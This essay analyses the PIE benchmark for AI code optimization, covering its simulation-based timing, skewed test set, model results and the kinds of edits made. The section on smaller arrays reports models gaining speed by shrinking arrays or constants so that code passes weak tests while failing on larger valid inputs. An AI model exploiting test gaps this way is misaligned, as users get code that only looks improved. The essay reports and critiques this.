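On a real processor, the slow program would handle 10,000 items in about 33 milliseconds, and a judge would accept it. In gem5, the larger test would run far past the limit. Once the team had removed that test, the better algorithm's measured speedup would be at most a factor of 100, and less after adding the time both programs need to start up. Removing the test would not reduce the speedup from an edit that makes every step twice as fast, because that speedup is the same for a list of any length. If the removed tests did have large inputs, PIE's speedups understate the value of better algorithms relative to small improvements in the code.

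The limit also makes the results depend somewhat on the real machine again, because it counts host seconds. A simulation that finishes in 110 seconds on one computer may need 130 on another and be cut off, leaving the program without a time. Running too many simulations at once could have the same effect.

Shypula and colleagues warn in their documentation that a slow host may cause programs close to the two-minute limit to time out. They expect this to affect modest optimizations more than aggressive ones. A program that a model has made ten times faster finishes well within the limit even on a slow host, but one that saves only 15% of the running time may not. A slow host can therefore widen the gap between a strong model and a weak one, and two research groups using gem5 with identical settings can get slightly different scores.

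Even with the limit, testing a model takes a long time. The test set has 978 programs with a median of 104 tests per problem, so evaluation takes roughly 100,000 simulations for one version of each program and 800,000 for Best@8. If every simulation ran to the limit, a computer running 24 at a time would need six days for one version of each program and 47 days for eight. Most finish sooner, but AlexShypula estimated that a full evaluation could still take many days or longer. AlexShypula suggested using just one pair from each problem, and keeping all the tests to check correctness but only a handful to measure speed, which would probably be enough.

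### Half of the test set comes from one problem

The 978 test pairs average 24 per problem, but they are distributed very unevenly. In *ECO*, a paper on prompting models with explanations of why programs are slow, Kim, Hahn and colleagues (2025) counted the test pairs for each problem. One problem has 481 pairs, and three problems together have more than 600. The other 38 problems have an average of fewer than ten each.

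Solutions to the same problem tend to be slow for the same reasons, so 481 solutions to one problem are much weaker evidence than 481 solutions to different problems. Two test programs picked at random have at least a 24% chance of solving the same problem, compared with about 2% if the programs were spread evenly across the problems.

A model can do well on such a test by knowing one trick. Suppose it makes all 481 programs for the largest problem ten times faster and leaves the rest unchanged. Its mean speedup is

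(481 × 10 + 497 × 1) / 978 = 5.4×,

and its percent optimized is 49%. If each of the 41 problems counted equally, the same model would have a mean speedup of 1.2× and a percent optimized of 2.4%. Comparisons between models can also turn on a single problem. Two models that differ by 20 percentage points on its 481 programs, and nowhere else, differ by almost 10 points overall.

Kim and three co-authors, from Yonsei and Sungkyunkwan universities in South Korea, built a smaller and more balanced test set. They kept at most ten programs per problem, which left 255 programs from all 41 problems. In the example above, the model with one trick would score about 1.35× on this set. The paper's statistics table lists a maximum of 100 programs per problem and an average of 1.00. The maximum exceeds the cap of ten, and 255 programs over 41 problems average 6.2, so both figures are almost certainly misprints.

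Kim and colleagues also found that many of the tests were exact or near duplicates. They grouped inputs that shared short sequences of text, discarded the repeats and kept at most ten tests per problem, preferring official tests to generated ones. Running one version of every program now takes at most 2,550 simulations, about a fortieth of the original number.

The balanced set gives a better idea of how widely a model's skill extends, but it tests correctness less thoroughly. A program that fails only on an unusual input is more likely to pass ten tests than 104, even if many of the 104 are similar. AlexShypula's suggestion of keeping every test for correctness would avoid this and take little extra computation, because only the few tests that measure speed need gem5. A program can run its correctness tests on an ordinary processor in a fraction of a second.

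## What models learned from the simulated speedups

Shypula and colleagues used the relabelled pairs to test three language models from 2023 on the 978 slow programs in the test set. These were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, OpenAI models whose weights were not public, and CodeLlama, an open family of code models, in versions with 7, 13 and 34 billion parameters. The team prompted all the models and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and the two smaller CodeLlamas, but OpenAI did not yet offer fine-tuning for GPT-4. These models are now several generations old, so their scores are more useful for comparing methods than for judging what language models can do.

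### Prompting

The simplest prompt was "Given the program below, improve its performance", followed by the program. With one attempt per program, GPT-3.5 made 16.3% of the 978 test programs at least 10% faster, and CodeLlama 13B did so for 0.4%.

The few-shot prompt used the same two slow-fast pairs for every program. This helped GPT-4 but made GPT-3.5 worse. Shypula and colleagues suggest that fixed examples may restrict a model to the kinds of edits they show. A third prompt kept the examples and added chain-of-thought prompting, which told the model to write out how the program could be made faster before rewriting it.

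The fourth method, dynamic retrieval, chooses examples for each program. A separate model turns each program into a list of numbers, so that similar programs get similar lists. A search then finds the training programs closest to the one that needs speeding up, and the prompt includes them with their faster versions. The table gives results with four retrieved pairs.

| Prompt | Model | Optimized, Best@1 | Speedup, Best@1 | Correct, Best@1 | Optimized, Best@8 | Speedup, Best@8 | Correct, Best@8 |
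|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | CodeLlama 34B | 2.9% | 1.05× | 44.3% | 18.9% | 1.26× | 85.0% |
| Instruction only | GPT-3.5 | 16.3% | 1.20× | 80.7% | 39.2% | 1.54× | 98.8% |
| Instruction only | GPT-4 | 8.5% | 1.15× | 93.3% | 21.2% | 1.31× | 98.8% |
| Two fixed examples | GPT-3.5 | 11.5% | 1.13× | 81.0% | 29.0% | 1.38× | 95.9% |
| Two fixed examples | GPT-4 | 18.9% | 1.25× | 82.8% | 36.4% | 1.44× | 99.0% |
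| Chain of thought | CodeLlama 34B | 4.0% | 1.08× | 30.3% | 19.6% | 1.30× | 78.7% |
| Chain of thought | GPT-3.5 | 21.4% | 1.25× | 66.0% | 43.0% | 1.60× | 91.7% |
| Chain of thought | GPT-4 | 27.0% | 1.32× | 63.1% | 42.7% | 1.58× | 84.9% |
| Dynamic retrieval | CodeLlama 34B | 11.7% | 1.34× | 30.6% | 42.5% | 2.43× | 73.6% |
| Dynamic retrieval | GPT-3.5 | 28.0% | 1.55× | 79.7% | 51.6% | 2.19× | 95.7% |
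| Dynamic retrieval | GPT-4 | 51.0% | 2.53× | 79.3% | 76.1% | 3.93× | 95.7% |

GPT-3.5 achieved the best result without any PIE data, a 1.54× speedup. Chain-of-thought prompting raised this to 1.60×, though the prompt included two PIE pairs. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 with one chain-of-thought attempt but slightly worse with eight. The team suspects GPT-4's eight answers were too similar for the extra attempts to help much.

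Retrieval helped every model, GPT-4 most of all. With eight attempts, GPT-4's speedup rose from 1.58× with chain-of-thought prompting to 3.93× with retrieval, with no change to its weights. GPT-4 could evidently make many of these edits already, but rarely did so unless the prompt included a relevant example.

No test problem appears in the training data, so the retrieved examples don't contain solutions to the problem being tested. In one case that Shypula and colleagues print, the program to speed up reads a number N and a word, and if the word is longer than N letters, it removes the surplus letters one at a time and adds three dots. The closest training program is the one described earlier that counts runs of identical letters with a stack. Both programs read a number and then some letters through `cin`, and add characters one at a time to a container.

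Retrieving at least one pair mattered more than how many were retrieved. In an early set of runs with CodeLlama 34B, one pair gave a 2.26× speedup at Best@8, two gave 2.57× and four gave 2.47×.

### Training on every pair or on the best 5%

For ordinary fine-tuning, the team trained CodeLlama once through all 77,967 pairs, which took 24 to 36 hours on eight graphics processors.

The pairs are unevenly spread over the problems, and their speedups range from small to very large. The team therefore also made a high-quality subset of 4,085 pairs by taking those with the largest speedups, up to four per problem. This subset has about 5% of the pairs but still covers practically all of the 1,474 training problems, with an average of 2.77 pairs per problem. The team trained GPT-3.5 only on this subset and additions to it, because OpenAI charged for training.

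| Training data | Model | Optimized, Best@1 | Speedup, Best@1 | Correct, Best@1 | Optimized, Best@8 | Speedup, Best@8 | Correct, Best@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | CodeLlama 7B | 9.2% | 1.31× | 55.2% | 35.6% | 2.21× | 74.0% |
| All pairs | CodeLlama 13B | 12.8% | 1.52× | 55.4% | 43.8% | 2.71× | 75.5% |
| High-quality subset | CodeLlama 7B | 10.3% | 1.40× | 76.4% | 45.3% | 3.14× | 87.6% |
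| High-quality subset | CodeLlama 13B | 11.6% | 1.43× | 70.6% | 47.8% | 3.43× | 85.1% |
| High-quality subset | GPT-3.5 | 38.5% | 2.70× | 59.1% | 86.7% | 6.74× | 95.4% |
| All pairs, with tags | CodeLlama 7B | 25.2% | 2.45× | 34.8% | 57.0% | 4.86× | 63.9% |
| All pairs, with tags | CodeLlama 13B | 32.0% | 2.95× | 38.5% | 66.6% | 5.65× | 71.0% |
| Subset and synthetic pairs | CodeLlama 7B | 15.3% | 1.59× | 75.8% | 46.2% | 3.32× | 87.4% |
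| Subset and synthetic pairs | CodeLlama 13B | 14.3% | 1.61× | 76.3% | 49.7% | 3.51× | 86.2% |
| Subset and synthetic pairs | GPT-3.5 | 45.5% | 3.02× | 61.6% | 87.6% | 6.86× | 95.1% |

Training on any of these sets raised CodeLlama 13B's speedup well above the 1.21× it had reached with two fixed examples and eight attempts. GPT-3.5 gained far more. Its Best@8 speedup was 1.54× with an instruction alone, 2.19× with retrieval, and 6.74× after training on only 4,085 pairs.

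Training on the high-quality subset instead of the full set raised CodeLlama 13B's speedup from 2.71× to 3.43× with eight attempts. With a single attempt, the speedup fell slightly, from 1.52× to 1.43×, although more of the model's programs were correct. Shypula and colleagues report much stronger results from the subset, which is true of the eight-attempt results but not the single-attempt ones.

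It's unclear why the subset helped. It has larger speedups than the full set and is spread more evenly over problems, and the team did not test these two differences separately. They also trained on the subset until the model stopped improving, but went through the full set only once.

### Asking for ten out of ten

A model that learns from all pairs learns to imitate good and mediocre edits alike. Suppose that for some kind of slow program, one training edit in ten gives a speedup of 10× and the other nine give 1.2×. A model that imitates these proportions perfectly will average

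0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 1.2 = 2.08×

in a single attempt, even though it has learned the 10× edit. Discarding the weaker pairs is one remedy, but it throws away most of the data.

Performance-conditioned training keeps every pair and labels it. For each problem, the team ranked the fast programs by their performance in gem5, then tagged the top 10% with 10, the next 10% with 9, and so on down to 1.

In training, the prompt for a pair tagged 7 begins "This is a slow program we want to optimize to score 7/10", followed by the slow program, a heading that repeats the score, and the fast program. The model learns from this which kind of edit goes with which score. At test time, the score in the prompt is always 10/10. The idea comes partly from offline reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from a fixed record of good and bad attempts.

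A tag gives only a program's rank within its own problem. If 20 programs all run in 10.0 to 10.1 milliseconds, the slowest two still get a 1, though they are nearly as fast as the best. A slow program can also get a 10 if nobody found a fast one.

The paper describes a ranking of solutions, but the prompt template's name in Shypula and colleagues' code ends in "speedup_pctile", which suggests percentiles of speedup, so it is unclear which the team ranked. The two rankings can differ because the same fast program has a larger speedup when the program it is paired with is slower.

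Ranks like these need reproducible times. In the first release, a 10% timing error could have moved a program ahead of many others with similar times, and the model would have learned to associate high scores with lucky measurements.

The tags roughly doubled CodeLlama 13B's speedup over ordinary training on the same pairs, from 1.52× to 2.95× in one attempt and from 2.71× to 5.65× with eight. The share of programs it improved in one attempt rose from 12.8% to 32.0%. The improvements were also larger. Since failures count as 1.0×, the average speedup among the improved programs must have been about

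1 + (2.95 − 1) / 0.320 = 7.1×

with tags and roughly 5× without. This is the cleanest comparison in the paper, since the model and the pairs were the same and only the tags differed.

The best method may depend on the task, though. Two 2024 papers used PIE's methods as baselines for Python. *ACECode* adapted performance-conditioned training, including the request for 10/10, to writing new programs. *EffiCoder* used EffiBench, a benchmark for the efficiency of generated code, to compare CodeLlama 7B models trained with PIE's various methods. Of these, ordinary training on all pairs did best, cutting running time by 19.6%. The methods ranked differently than in PIE, but this doesn't contradict PIE's result, because writing a new program is a different task from speeding up an existing one.

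### Pairs written by language models

People had written solutions to only 1,474 training problems, so Shypula and colleagues used language models to make more pairs. They gave GPT-3.5 two problem descriptions from the dataset, each with an accepted solution. They told it to write a third program, as novel as possible, that takes the same input as the second but produces different outputs. Because the input format stayed the same, existing test inputs would also work for the new program.

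About 10,000 attempts yielded 6,553 programs that behaved differently from every program in PIE. To find duplicates among them, the team ran the programs on the test inputs, more than 1.4 million runs in all, and grouped those that always gave the same outputs. This left 3,314 distinct programs. The job took less than 72 hours on one 24-core desktop processor.

A version of GPT-3.5 trained on PIE then wrote a faster version of each program. The team kept a pair only if the new program was at least five times faster, and kept at most three pairs from any set of programs that behaved identically. That left 1,485 pairs, which brought the high-quality subset to 5,570.

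Shypula and colleagues explain in their repository that they call this self-play because one model sets the tasks and another solves them. Unlike self-play in chess or Go, it ran for only one round, and neither model learned from the other's results.

The synthetic pairs produced modest gains. GPT-3.5's speedup rose from 2.70× to 3.02× with a single attempt, but only from 6.74× to 6.86× with eight. The share of programs it optimized with eight attempts rose from 86.7% to 87.6%, a difference of nine programs. The synthetic pairs therefore contributed very little to the paper's headline figure of 6.86×. CodeLlama 13B improved by similar amounts, from 1.43× to 1.61× with one attempt and from 3.43× to 3.51× with eight.

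To test whether more training data would help whatever its source, Shypula and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 on a similar number of pairs written entirely by people, and its single-attempt results got worse. They give no scores for this run. In the paper, they describe its training set as 5,793 pairs with at most eight duplicates, but in the repository they describe it as the original subset plus the 1,485 next-best pairs, which would make 5,570.

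The control makes it unlikely that quantity alone explains the gain. But the next-best human pairs had smaller speedups than those already in the subset, while every synthetic pair had a speedup of at least 5×. The control therefore can't show whether the synthetic pairs may have helped because they covered new problems or because their speedups were large.

A later test by another group roughly supports the single-attempt figures. In *PerfCoder*, Yang, Lu and colleagues (2025) measured, using 20 tests per program, a 1.73× speedup for a CodeLlama model trained on high-quality PIE pairs and 1.96× for GPT-5 without that training.

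### Wrong programs and slow ones

A model fails if its program is wrong, or if it is correct but isn't at least 10% faster. Readers can use the published percentages to calculate how often each happened in a single attempt.

| Model and method | At least 10% faster | Correct, but not 10% faster | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, instruction only | 8.5% | 84.8% | 6.7% |
| GPT-4, dynamic retrieval | 51.0% | 28.3% | 20.7% |
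| CodeLlama 13B, all pairs | 12.8% | 42.6% | 44.6% |
| CodeLlama 13B, high-quality subset | 11.6% | 59.0% | 29.4% |
| CodeLlama 13B, all pairs with tags | 32.0% | 6.5% | 61.5% |
| GPT-3.5, subset and synthetic pairs | 45.5% | 16.1% | 38.4% |

GPT-4 with a bare instruction rarely broke a program, but it also rarely made one much faster. CodeLlama 13B with tags got three out of five programs wrong, but 83% of its correct programs were at least 10% faster, compared with 23% after ordinary training on the same pairs. Asking for a top score apparently led the model to attempt bigger changes, which are easier to get wrong.

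With one attempt per program, the best GPT-3.5 model failed to achieve a 10% improvement on 533 of 978 programs. Of these 533 attempts, 376 were incorrect and 157 were correct but too slow. Improving correctness would therefore help the model more than attempting more aggressive optimizations, at least if the incorrect programs would be fast enough once fixed.

The tagged CodeLlama would be close to useless without good tests, since more than half of its answers would introduce a bug. Training on the high-quality subset gives a lower speedup but far fewer wrong programs, so it could well be the better choice for code with few tests.

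More attempts fix only some of the failures. If each attempt by the tagged CodeLlama had an independent 38.5% chance of being correct on every program, eight attempts would produce at least one correct version for

1 − 0.615⁸ = 98%

of the programs. The actual figure is 71.0%. The model must therefore fail again and again on some programs while often succeeding on others. GPT-3.5 with synthetic pairs does better, with 95.1% against an expected figure above 99.9%. With nearly half of the test set coming from one problem, a weakness on a single problem could account for much of such a gap.

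### Low-rank adapters

All the training so far changed every weight in CodeLlama. A cheaper method, the low-rank adapter or LoRA, leaves the original weights alone and learns a small correction to them. If W is a table of weights with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, the model uses

W + s·B·A,

where B has 4,096 rows and 32 columns, A has 32 rows and 4,096 columns, and s is a fixed scale. Training changes only A and B. They have 262,144 numbers between them, against about 16.8 million in W, or 1.6% as many. The 32 is called the rank, and it limits how complicated the correction can be.

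Shypula and colleagues tried adapters of rank 32 on CodeLlama and got almost nothing.

| Training data | Model | Speedup at Best@8, adapter | Speedup at Best@8, all weights | Correct at Best@8, adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | CodeLlama 7B | 1.17× | 2.21× | 87.5% |
| All pairs | CodeLlama 13B | 1.15× | 2.71× | 90.9% |
| High-quality subset | CodeLlama 13B | 1.17× | 3.43× | 91.0% |

With two examples in the prompt, the untrained models reached similar speedups, 1.15× for the 7-billion-parameter version and 1.21× for the 13-billion one. In a single attempt, the adapters improved at most about 1% of the programs. The models had become fairly good at writing correct programs but had hardly learned to make them faster.

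The team lists only one rank and one scale, so this result shows only that one configuration failed. A higher rank, a larger scale or longer training might have worked better.

### Comparing the models with programmers

In their abstract, Shypula and colleagues compare the model's 6.86× speedup with 3.66× for individual programmers. The human figure is the average speedup over the 978 test pairs, each made up of a slow and a fast program by the same person. The model's figure uses the best of eight attempts by GPT-3.5, meaning the one that ran fastest in simulation among those that passed the tests. The same model's first attempt averaged 3.02×, below the human figure.

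Comparing the model's average of 3.02× with the human average of 3.66× isn't quite fair to the model either. A pair enters the test set only if the person made the program more than 10% faster, so the human average contains no failures, while the model's average counts each failure as 1.0×. GPT-3.5's average speedup was about 5.4× on the programs it improved in one attempt, though these may have been the easier ones.

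People also had advantages over the model. They knew the problem they were solving, whereas the model's prompt contained only the program. They could test their work before submitting it and try again after seeing the judge's verdict. But many probably had no reason to make their programs as fast as possible, since meeting the time limit was enough. The result supports the narrower claim that a trained model with eight attempts, good tests and a simulator produces larger speedups than a contestant's typical resubmission.

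A resubmission is often much slower than the best available solution. When Yang and colleagues reworked PIE's training pairs, they replaced 12,350 of the 30,649 human-written target programs because these took more than twice as long to run as the best known solution to the same problem.

Shypula and colleagues also compared the model's programs with the fastest human program for each problem. They searched 118,841 accepted solutions to the test problems and increased the model's attempts from eight to 40 per program, for 39,129 in all. The fastest human programs gave a speedup of 9.56× and the model's fastest gave 9.64×.

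The difference is less than 1%, which is practically a tie, although the paper describes the result as a new upper limit. One problem could easily account for the difference. If both figures are averages over the 978 test programs, a gap of 0.08 amounts to about 78 in the sum of the speedups. The largest problem has 481 programs, so the whole gap would appear if the model's best solution to that problem gave a speedup only 0.16 higher than the best human one, such as 10.16× instead of 10×.

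The number of attempts also differs greatly between problems. The team took the model's fastest program for each problem, which pooled attempts that started from different people's slow programs. This gives about 19,000 attempts for the largest problem and 200 for a problem with five test programs. The rise from 6.86× to 9.64× comes partly from this pooling, not only from giving each program more attempts. Still, a 2023 model trained on a few thousand pairs from other problems could match the fastest of nearly 3,000 human solutions per problem on average.

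An earlier abstract from November 2023 claimed that the model surpassed "the best human performance (4.06×)". The results table in Shypula and colleagues' earlier text lists two human speedups, 4.06× for the best human and 3.64× for the same human. The 3.66× in the final abstract evidently corresponds to the second figure and doesn't correct the first. The best human figure rose to 9.56× once the team had searched all the accepted solutions. They don't explain why the earlier figure was so much lower.

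CodeLlama 13B's 5.65× speedup is above the old figure for the best human but well below the new one. The project's repository still describes the model as outperforming "the best human programmer".

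## Which kinds of edits made programs faster

To find out which kinds of edits made programs faster, Shypula and colleagues examined 120 pairs of programs by hand, each with a slow program and a faster version written by the fine-tuned GPT-3.5. The results therefore describe the model's edits, not those of the human programmers whose pairs it was trained on.

| Kind of change | Share | Labels out of 123 | Typical edits |
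|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | 34.15% | 42 | Storing results instead of recomputing them, replacing a calculation with a formula |
| Input and output | 26.02% | 32 | Replacing `cin` and `cout` with `scanf` and `printf` |
| Data structures | 21.14% | 26 | Replacing vectors with arrays, removing pointers |
| Miscellaneous | 18.70% | 23 | Dropping needless initialization, replacing costly function calls with constants |

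The paper gives only the percentages. They match whole numbers out of 123, so a few pairs seem to have more than one label. The percentages count edits and don't measure how much speedup each kind produced, so a third of the edits could account for nearly all of the gain or very little of it.

The shares also depend on the test set. If the 120 pairs are spread like the test programs, about 59 come from the one problem that supplies half of the set. Anupam, Shypula and Bastani (2025), in *LLM Program Optimization via Retrieval Augmented Search*, had GPT-4o describe the algorithm in each slow test program, and 51.6% of the descriptions mention dynamic programming, which solves a large problem by storing the answers to smaller ones. These must include programs for the largest problem, because the other 40 problems together make up less than 51.6% of the set. Many of the slow programs therefore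 already used a reasonable algorithm, so changes to input, output and storage probably offered more of the remaining speedup than they would have with a different set of problems.

### Better algorithms

One of the model's edits replaced two sorts with a single pass. The program reads a list of ranges, each with a start and an end, and prints how many whole numbers lie in every range. The answer is the smallest end minus the largest start, plus one, or zero if that is negative. The slow version stores the starts and ends in two vectors, sorts both, and takes the last start and the first end. The model's version keeps only the largest start and smallest end seen so far. For 100,000 ranges, the two sorts make roughly 3.3 million comparisons and the single pass makes 200,000.

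In another example, the program reads k and x and prints the 2k − 1 consecutive numbers centred on x. The slow version counts from −1,000,000 to 1,000,000, checks at each step whether it has reached x, and prints the numbers when it has. That takes 2,000,001 steps even if k is 1 and the program prints only one number. The model's version counts only from x − k + 1 to x + k − 1.

A compiler couldn't safely make this change, because when x is 2,000,000 the slow program prints nothing and the fast one prints the numbers. The contest problem presumably rules out such an x, but a compiler has no access to the problem statement. The model's prompt didn't include the statement either, only the program, so its edit depended on a guess about which inputs mattered.

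The third program reads A, B and C and checks whether some multiple of A leaves remainder C when divided by B. The slow version tries every i and j from 0 to 999 and tests whether

A·i − B·j = C,

a million combinations in all. The model's version computes the remainder of A·i directly and tries only i from 0 to B − 1. This is enough because the remainders repeat after B steps: A·(i + B) is A·i plus a multiple of B. With A = 7 and B = 5, for instance, the multiples 0, 7, 14, 21 and 28 leave remainders 0, 2, 4, 1 and 3, and 35 starts the cycle again at 0. If B is 100, the search takes 100 steps instead of a million. Shypula and colleagues point out that the model could have made it faster still by stopping at the first match.

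Another slow program prints n factorial modulo 1,000,000,007, but first computes and stores the answers for every number up to 100,004. The model's version computes the product only up to n. For n = 10 this avoids almost all the work, but for n = 100,000 the two versions do nearly the same number of multiplications, and the only clear saving is the table's 800 kilobytes of memory.

According to Shypula and colleagues, the model often replaced recursion, in which a function calls itself, with dynamic programming. Kim and colleagues illustrate the difference with the Fibonacci numbers, where each number is the sum of the previous two. A recursive function that computes the 40th number by calling itself for the 39th and 38th repeats the same work and makes 331,160,281 calls. Dynamic programming stores each number for reuse and needs only 39 additions.

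### Faster input and output

The most common input and output edit replaced C++'s `cin` and `cout` with the older C functions `scanf` and `printf`, which do the same job. By default, C++ synchronizes its streams with the C functions so that a program can safely mix the two. In GCC's library, this leaves `cin` without its own buffer, so it gets every character through separate calls to the C library. Reading a six-digit number takes at least seven such calls, including one for the space after it. `scanf` reads directly from the C library's buffer. `cin` also checks before each read whether `cout` has output waiting and, if so, writes it out.

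Many slow programs also end each line with `endl`, which prints a line break and immediately sends the output to the operating system, so printing 100,000 lines takes 100,000 requests. With `printf` and an ordinary line break, the library collects several thousand characters before each request, at least when the output goes to a file.

The programmer could keep `cin` and get much of the benefit by adding two lines at the start of the program, one to turn off synchronization with the C functions and one to stop `cin` from flushing `cout`. If nothing else in the program uses the C++ streams, switching to `scanf` also removes some of the work of setting them up at startup. That work takes the same time whatever the size of the input, so it matters most in programs that run very briefly.

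### Arrays instead of vectors

A vector is a list that can grow while the program runs. When it is full, it allocates a larger block of memory and copies its contents there. GCC's library doubles the size each time, so adding 100,000 numbers one by one to an empty vector allocates 18 blocks and copies 131,071 numbers from old blocks to new ones. A fixed-size array avoids this, but the programmer has to choose a large enough size.

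Shypula and colleagues classify switching from vectors to arrays and using hash maps as data structure edits. A C++ `map` keeps its entries in order in a tree, so finding one among a million takes about 20 comparisons. A hash map computes the entry's approximate location from its key and usually needs only one or two comparisons. It doesn't keep the entries in order, so replacing a `map` with a hash map is safe only if the program never relies on that order.

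### Dividing the credit

Three of the five examples that Shypula and colleagues print also replace `cin` and `cout`. The edit that removed two sorts changed the algorithm, the input and output, and, by removing the vectors, the data structures. Yet the 120 pairs have only 123 labels, so at most three pairs can have more than one label if every pair has at least one. If the printed examples are typical, the team must usually have given a single label to an edit that made several kinds of change, and well over 26% of the edits may have included faster input or output.

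This also affects how to interpret the examples. In one of them, the task is again to print 2k − 1 consecutive numbers, and the slow program checks before each space whether it has just printed the last number. The model split the loop in two to remove this check, and it also replaced `cin` and `cout`. The second change very probably produced almost all of the speedup, because a comparison takes about one processor cycle, while turning a number into text and printing it takes far more. Shypula and colleagues nevertheless present the loop split as the optimization. The speedup in the remainder search is easier to attribute, because its slow version already used `scanf` and `printf`.

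The first release has one example in which the team measured the parts of an edit separately. A Python program counted how many times every number in a list could be halved before one became odd. Codex rewrote the loop and stopped using NumPy, a numerical library. Loading NumPy had taken most of the original running time, and removing the line that loads it accounted for 95% of the speedup. With that line gone, the new loop condition reduced the remaining running time by 72%, and the other changes took off another 22%.

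Measuring each change separately still doesn't give it a unique share of the speedup. Suppose a program spends 60 milliseconds reading its input, 30 sorting it and 10 on everything else. Faster reading saves 45 milliseconds and removing the sort saves 28, so together they cut the total from 100 milliseconds to 27, a speedup of 3.70×. Faster reading gives a speedup of 1.82× if it is the first change made, but 2.67× if the sort has already been removed.

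| Change | Time saved | Speedup if made first | Speedup if made second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster reading | 45 ms | 1.82× | 2.67× |
| No sorting | 28 ms | 1.39× | 2.04× |

Each change looks more effective when it comes second, because the program already runs faster by then. Each change saves the same amount of time in either order, at least when the changes don't affect each other, so time saved would be a better basis for dividing the credit than the speedup ratios PIE reports.

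The size of an edit also doesn't reliably predict how much faster it makes a program. In the first release, Codex and CodeGen sped up the same 229 Python programs. Codex changed 70% of the code on average, often replacing the core algorithm and sometimes renaming every variable, while CodeGen changed 56%. Their average speedups were nearly equal, at 2.75× and 2.73×.

A small edit can make a program much faster, at least in gem5. Anupam and colleagues describe a case in which GPT-4o, prompted with examples from PIE, replaced `cin` and `cout` and added a check that skips an unnecessary update when two values are equal. The edited program ran 10.06 times as fast as the original, compared with 1.8 times for the programmer's own edit. Most of the gain probably came from the change to input and output, because skipping an update is unlikely to make a program ten times faster unless the update is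 slow. If so, an edit that leaves the algorithm unchanged can produce a larger speedup than the paper's headline average of 6.86×.

### Speedups from smaller arrays

In 10 of the 120 pairs, the speedup came from making an array smaller. C++ contest programs often reserve an array big enough for the largest input the problem allows, and sometimes much bigger. If the program begins by filling the array with zeros, as the slow Collatz program did, shrinking the array avoids most of that work. Some programs also fill an entire table, so a smaller table takes fewer steps. Shrinking an array has little effect on speed if the program reads or writes few of its elements.

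A program with the smaller array passes the tests as long as every test input fits in it. Suppose a problem allows lists of up to 100,000 numbers, but the longest list in the tests has 900. A program with room for 1,000 passes every test. On a list of 5,000, it writes 4,000 numbers past the end of the array. C++ doesn't check for this, so the program may crash, overwrite other data and print a wrong answer, or happen to work.

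Shrinking an array can be a sensible improvement, for example from two million elements to 100,001 when the problem's limit is 100,000. Checking this requires the problem's limits, which the model didn't have. Some of the ten cases may therefore be sound edits, but passing the tests isn't enough to identify them.

PIE's tests are probably weakest at catching arrays that are too small, because the large inputs that would expose them may have been removed to stay within gem5's two-minute limit.

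Most of the model's wrong programs were easier to catch than one whose array is slightly too small, which is correct on every input except the largest. Shypula and colleagues analysed the attempts in which the GPT-3.5 trained with synthetic pairs failed to optimize a program. About 12.5% of these didn't compile, and 57.4% compiled but failed at least one test. Nearly half of the programs that compiled but failed a test failed at least 95% of their tests, and only about one in eight failed a quarter or fewer.

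Another model, CodeGen, had already shown the same behaviour in the first release. It sometimes reduced running time by lowering constants, commonly the size of a data structure or the number of loop iterations. Shypula and colleagues called such changes undesirable because they rely on strong assumptions about the input. They thought automatic code analysis could easily undo the changes, and recommended more varied tests. The second release has many more tests per problem, but the behaviour persisted.

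Shypula and colleagues acknowledge that the ten speedups from smaller arrays may not be genuine improvements, but say the vast majority of the gains don't have this problem. The hand count supports this, since 110 of the 120 pairs were unaffected. If the 120 pairs were a random sample, the true share of affected pairs would probably be between 5% and 15%. If smaller arrays accounted for 8.3% of the gain behind the 6.86× average, counting those programs as unimproved would lower the average to about 6.4×. The drop would be larger if shrinking arrays gave unusually high speedups, but the paper doesn't list speedups for the ten cases. The hand count also covers only arrays, so it may miss other shortcuts that depend on gaps in the tests.

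### What the human programmers changed

The programmers in PIE seem to have made mostly local changes. In *A Problem-Oriented Perspective and Anchor Verification for Code Optimization*, Ye, Ma and colleagues (2024) had people sort a sample of 100 PIE pairs into global changes to the algorithm, local optimizations and other modifications such as tidying the code. They did the same with a version of the dataset that pairs solutions by different programmers. Global changes were the majority in that version but a smaller share of PIE's pairs.

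Ye and colleagues found a consistent pattern when they compared program structure. They drew each program as a graph of its possible execution paths and counted the changes needed to turn the slow program's graph into the fast one's. PIE's pairs needed fewer changes than those in the rebuilt dataset, partly because the rebuilt dataset kept the pairs with the largest speedups for each problem. These edit categories differ from those in the analysis of GPT-3.5, where even removing a redundant check could count as algorithmic, so the two sets of results can't show whether the model changed algorithms more often than people did.

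Kim and colleagues looked for the reasons behind the speedups in the 4,085 high-quality pairs, as material for their prompting method, ECO. A language model described what made each slow program slow and how the fast one fixed it. The team then grouped similar descriptions by hand into four kinds of inefficiency:

| Inefficiency | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | A recursive function repeats the same calculations | Store the results |
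| Data structure | A vector holds a list whose size never changes | Use a fixed-size array |
| Library use | The program reads through `cin` or calls the costly power function `pow` | Use a faster alternative |
| Loop | The program sorts the same list on every pass | Sort once, before the loop |

Both programs in one of the paper's human-written pairs check whether the first and last letters of a text match and whether its length is odd. The faster version uses the same logic but reads the letters with `getchar` into a fixed-size array instead of a C++ string. Human edits, too, can rely on the exact form of the tests. This one keeps reading until it finds a line break, so it would run past the end of its array if the input lacked one.

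Kim and colleagues don't report how many of the 4,085 pairs belong to each group, and counting the language model's own labels would not be a good substitute. In an example from the paper, the model labelled a switch from `cout` to `printf` as an algorithmic change. It also gave 3 points out of 10 for replacing `i <= 9` with `i < 10`, though the two conditions are equivalent for whole numbers and the change should make no difference after compilation.

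The PIE paper reports which inefficiencies its automatic rules found in the slow test programs. Inefficient library use was the most common, mainly because of slow input and output, followed by poor algorithms. Problems with data structures and loops were less frequent. These results cover inefficiencies that people could have fixed, whether or not they did. The rules probably undercount algorithmic problems, because a rule that finds every `cin` is much easier to write than one that recognises a poor algorithm.

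Another automatic classification gave very different results. Yang and colleagues had a language model sort the edits in their reworked version of PIE into 15 categories, and common strategies such as loop unrolling dominated. Loop unrolling means writing out several passes of a loop so that the program spends less time on counting and checking. Contest programmers rarely do this by hand, and the model may have applied the term loosely. This version of PIE also replaced many of the fast programs with other people's solutions, so many of the classified edits aren't changes people made to their own code.

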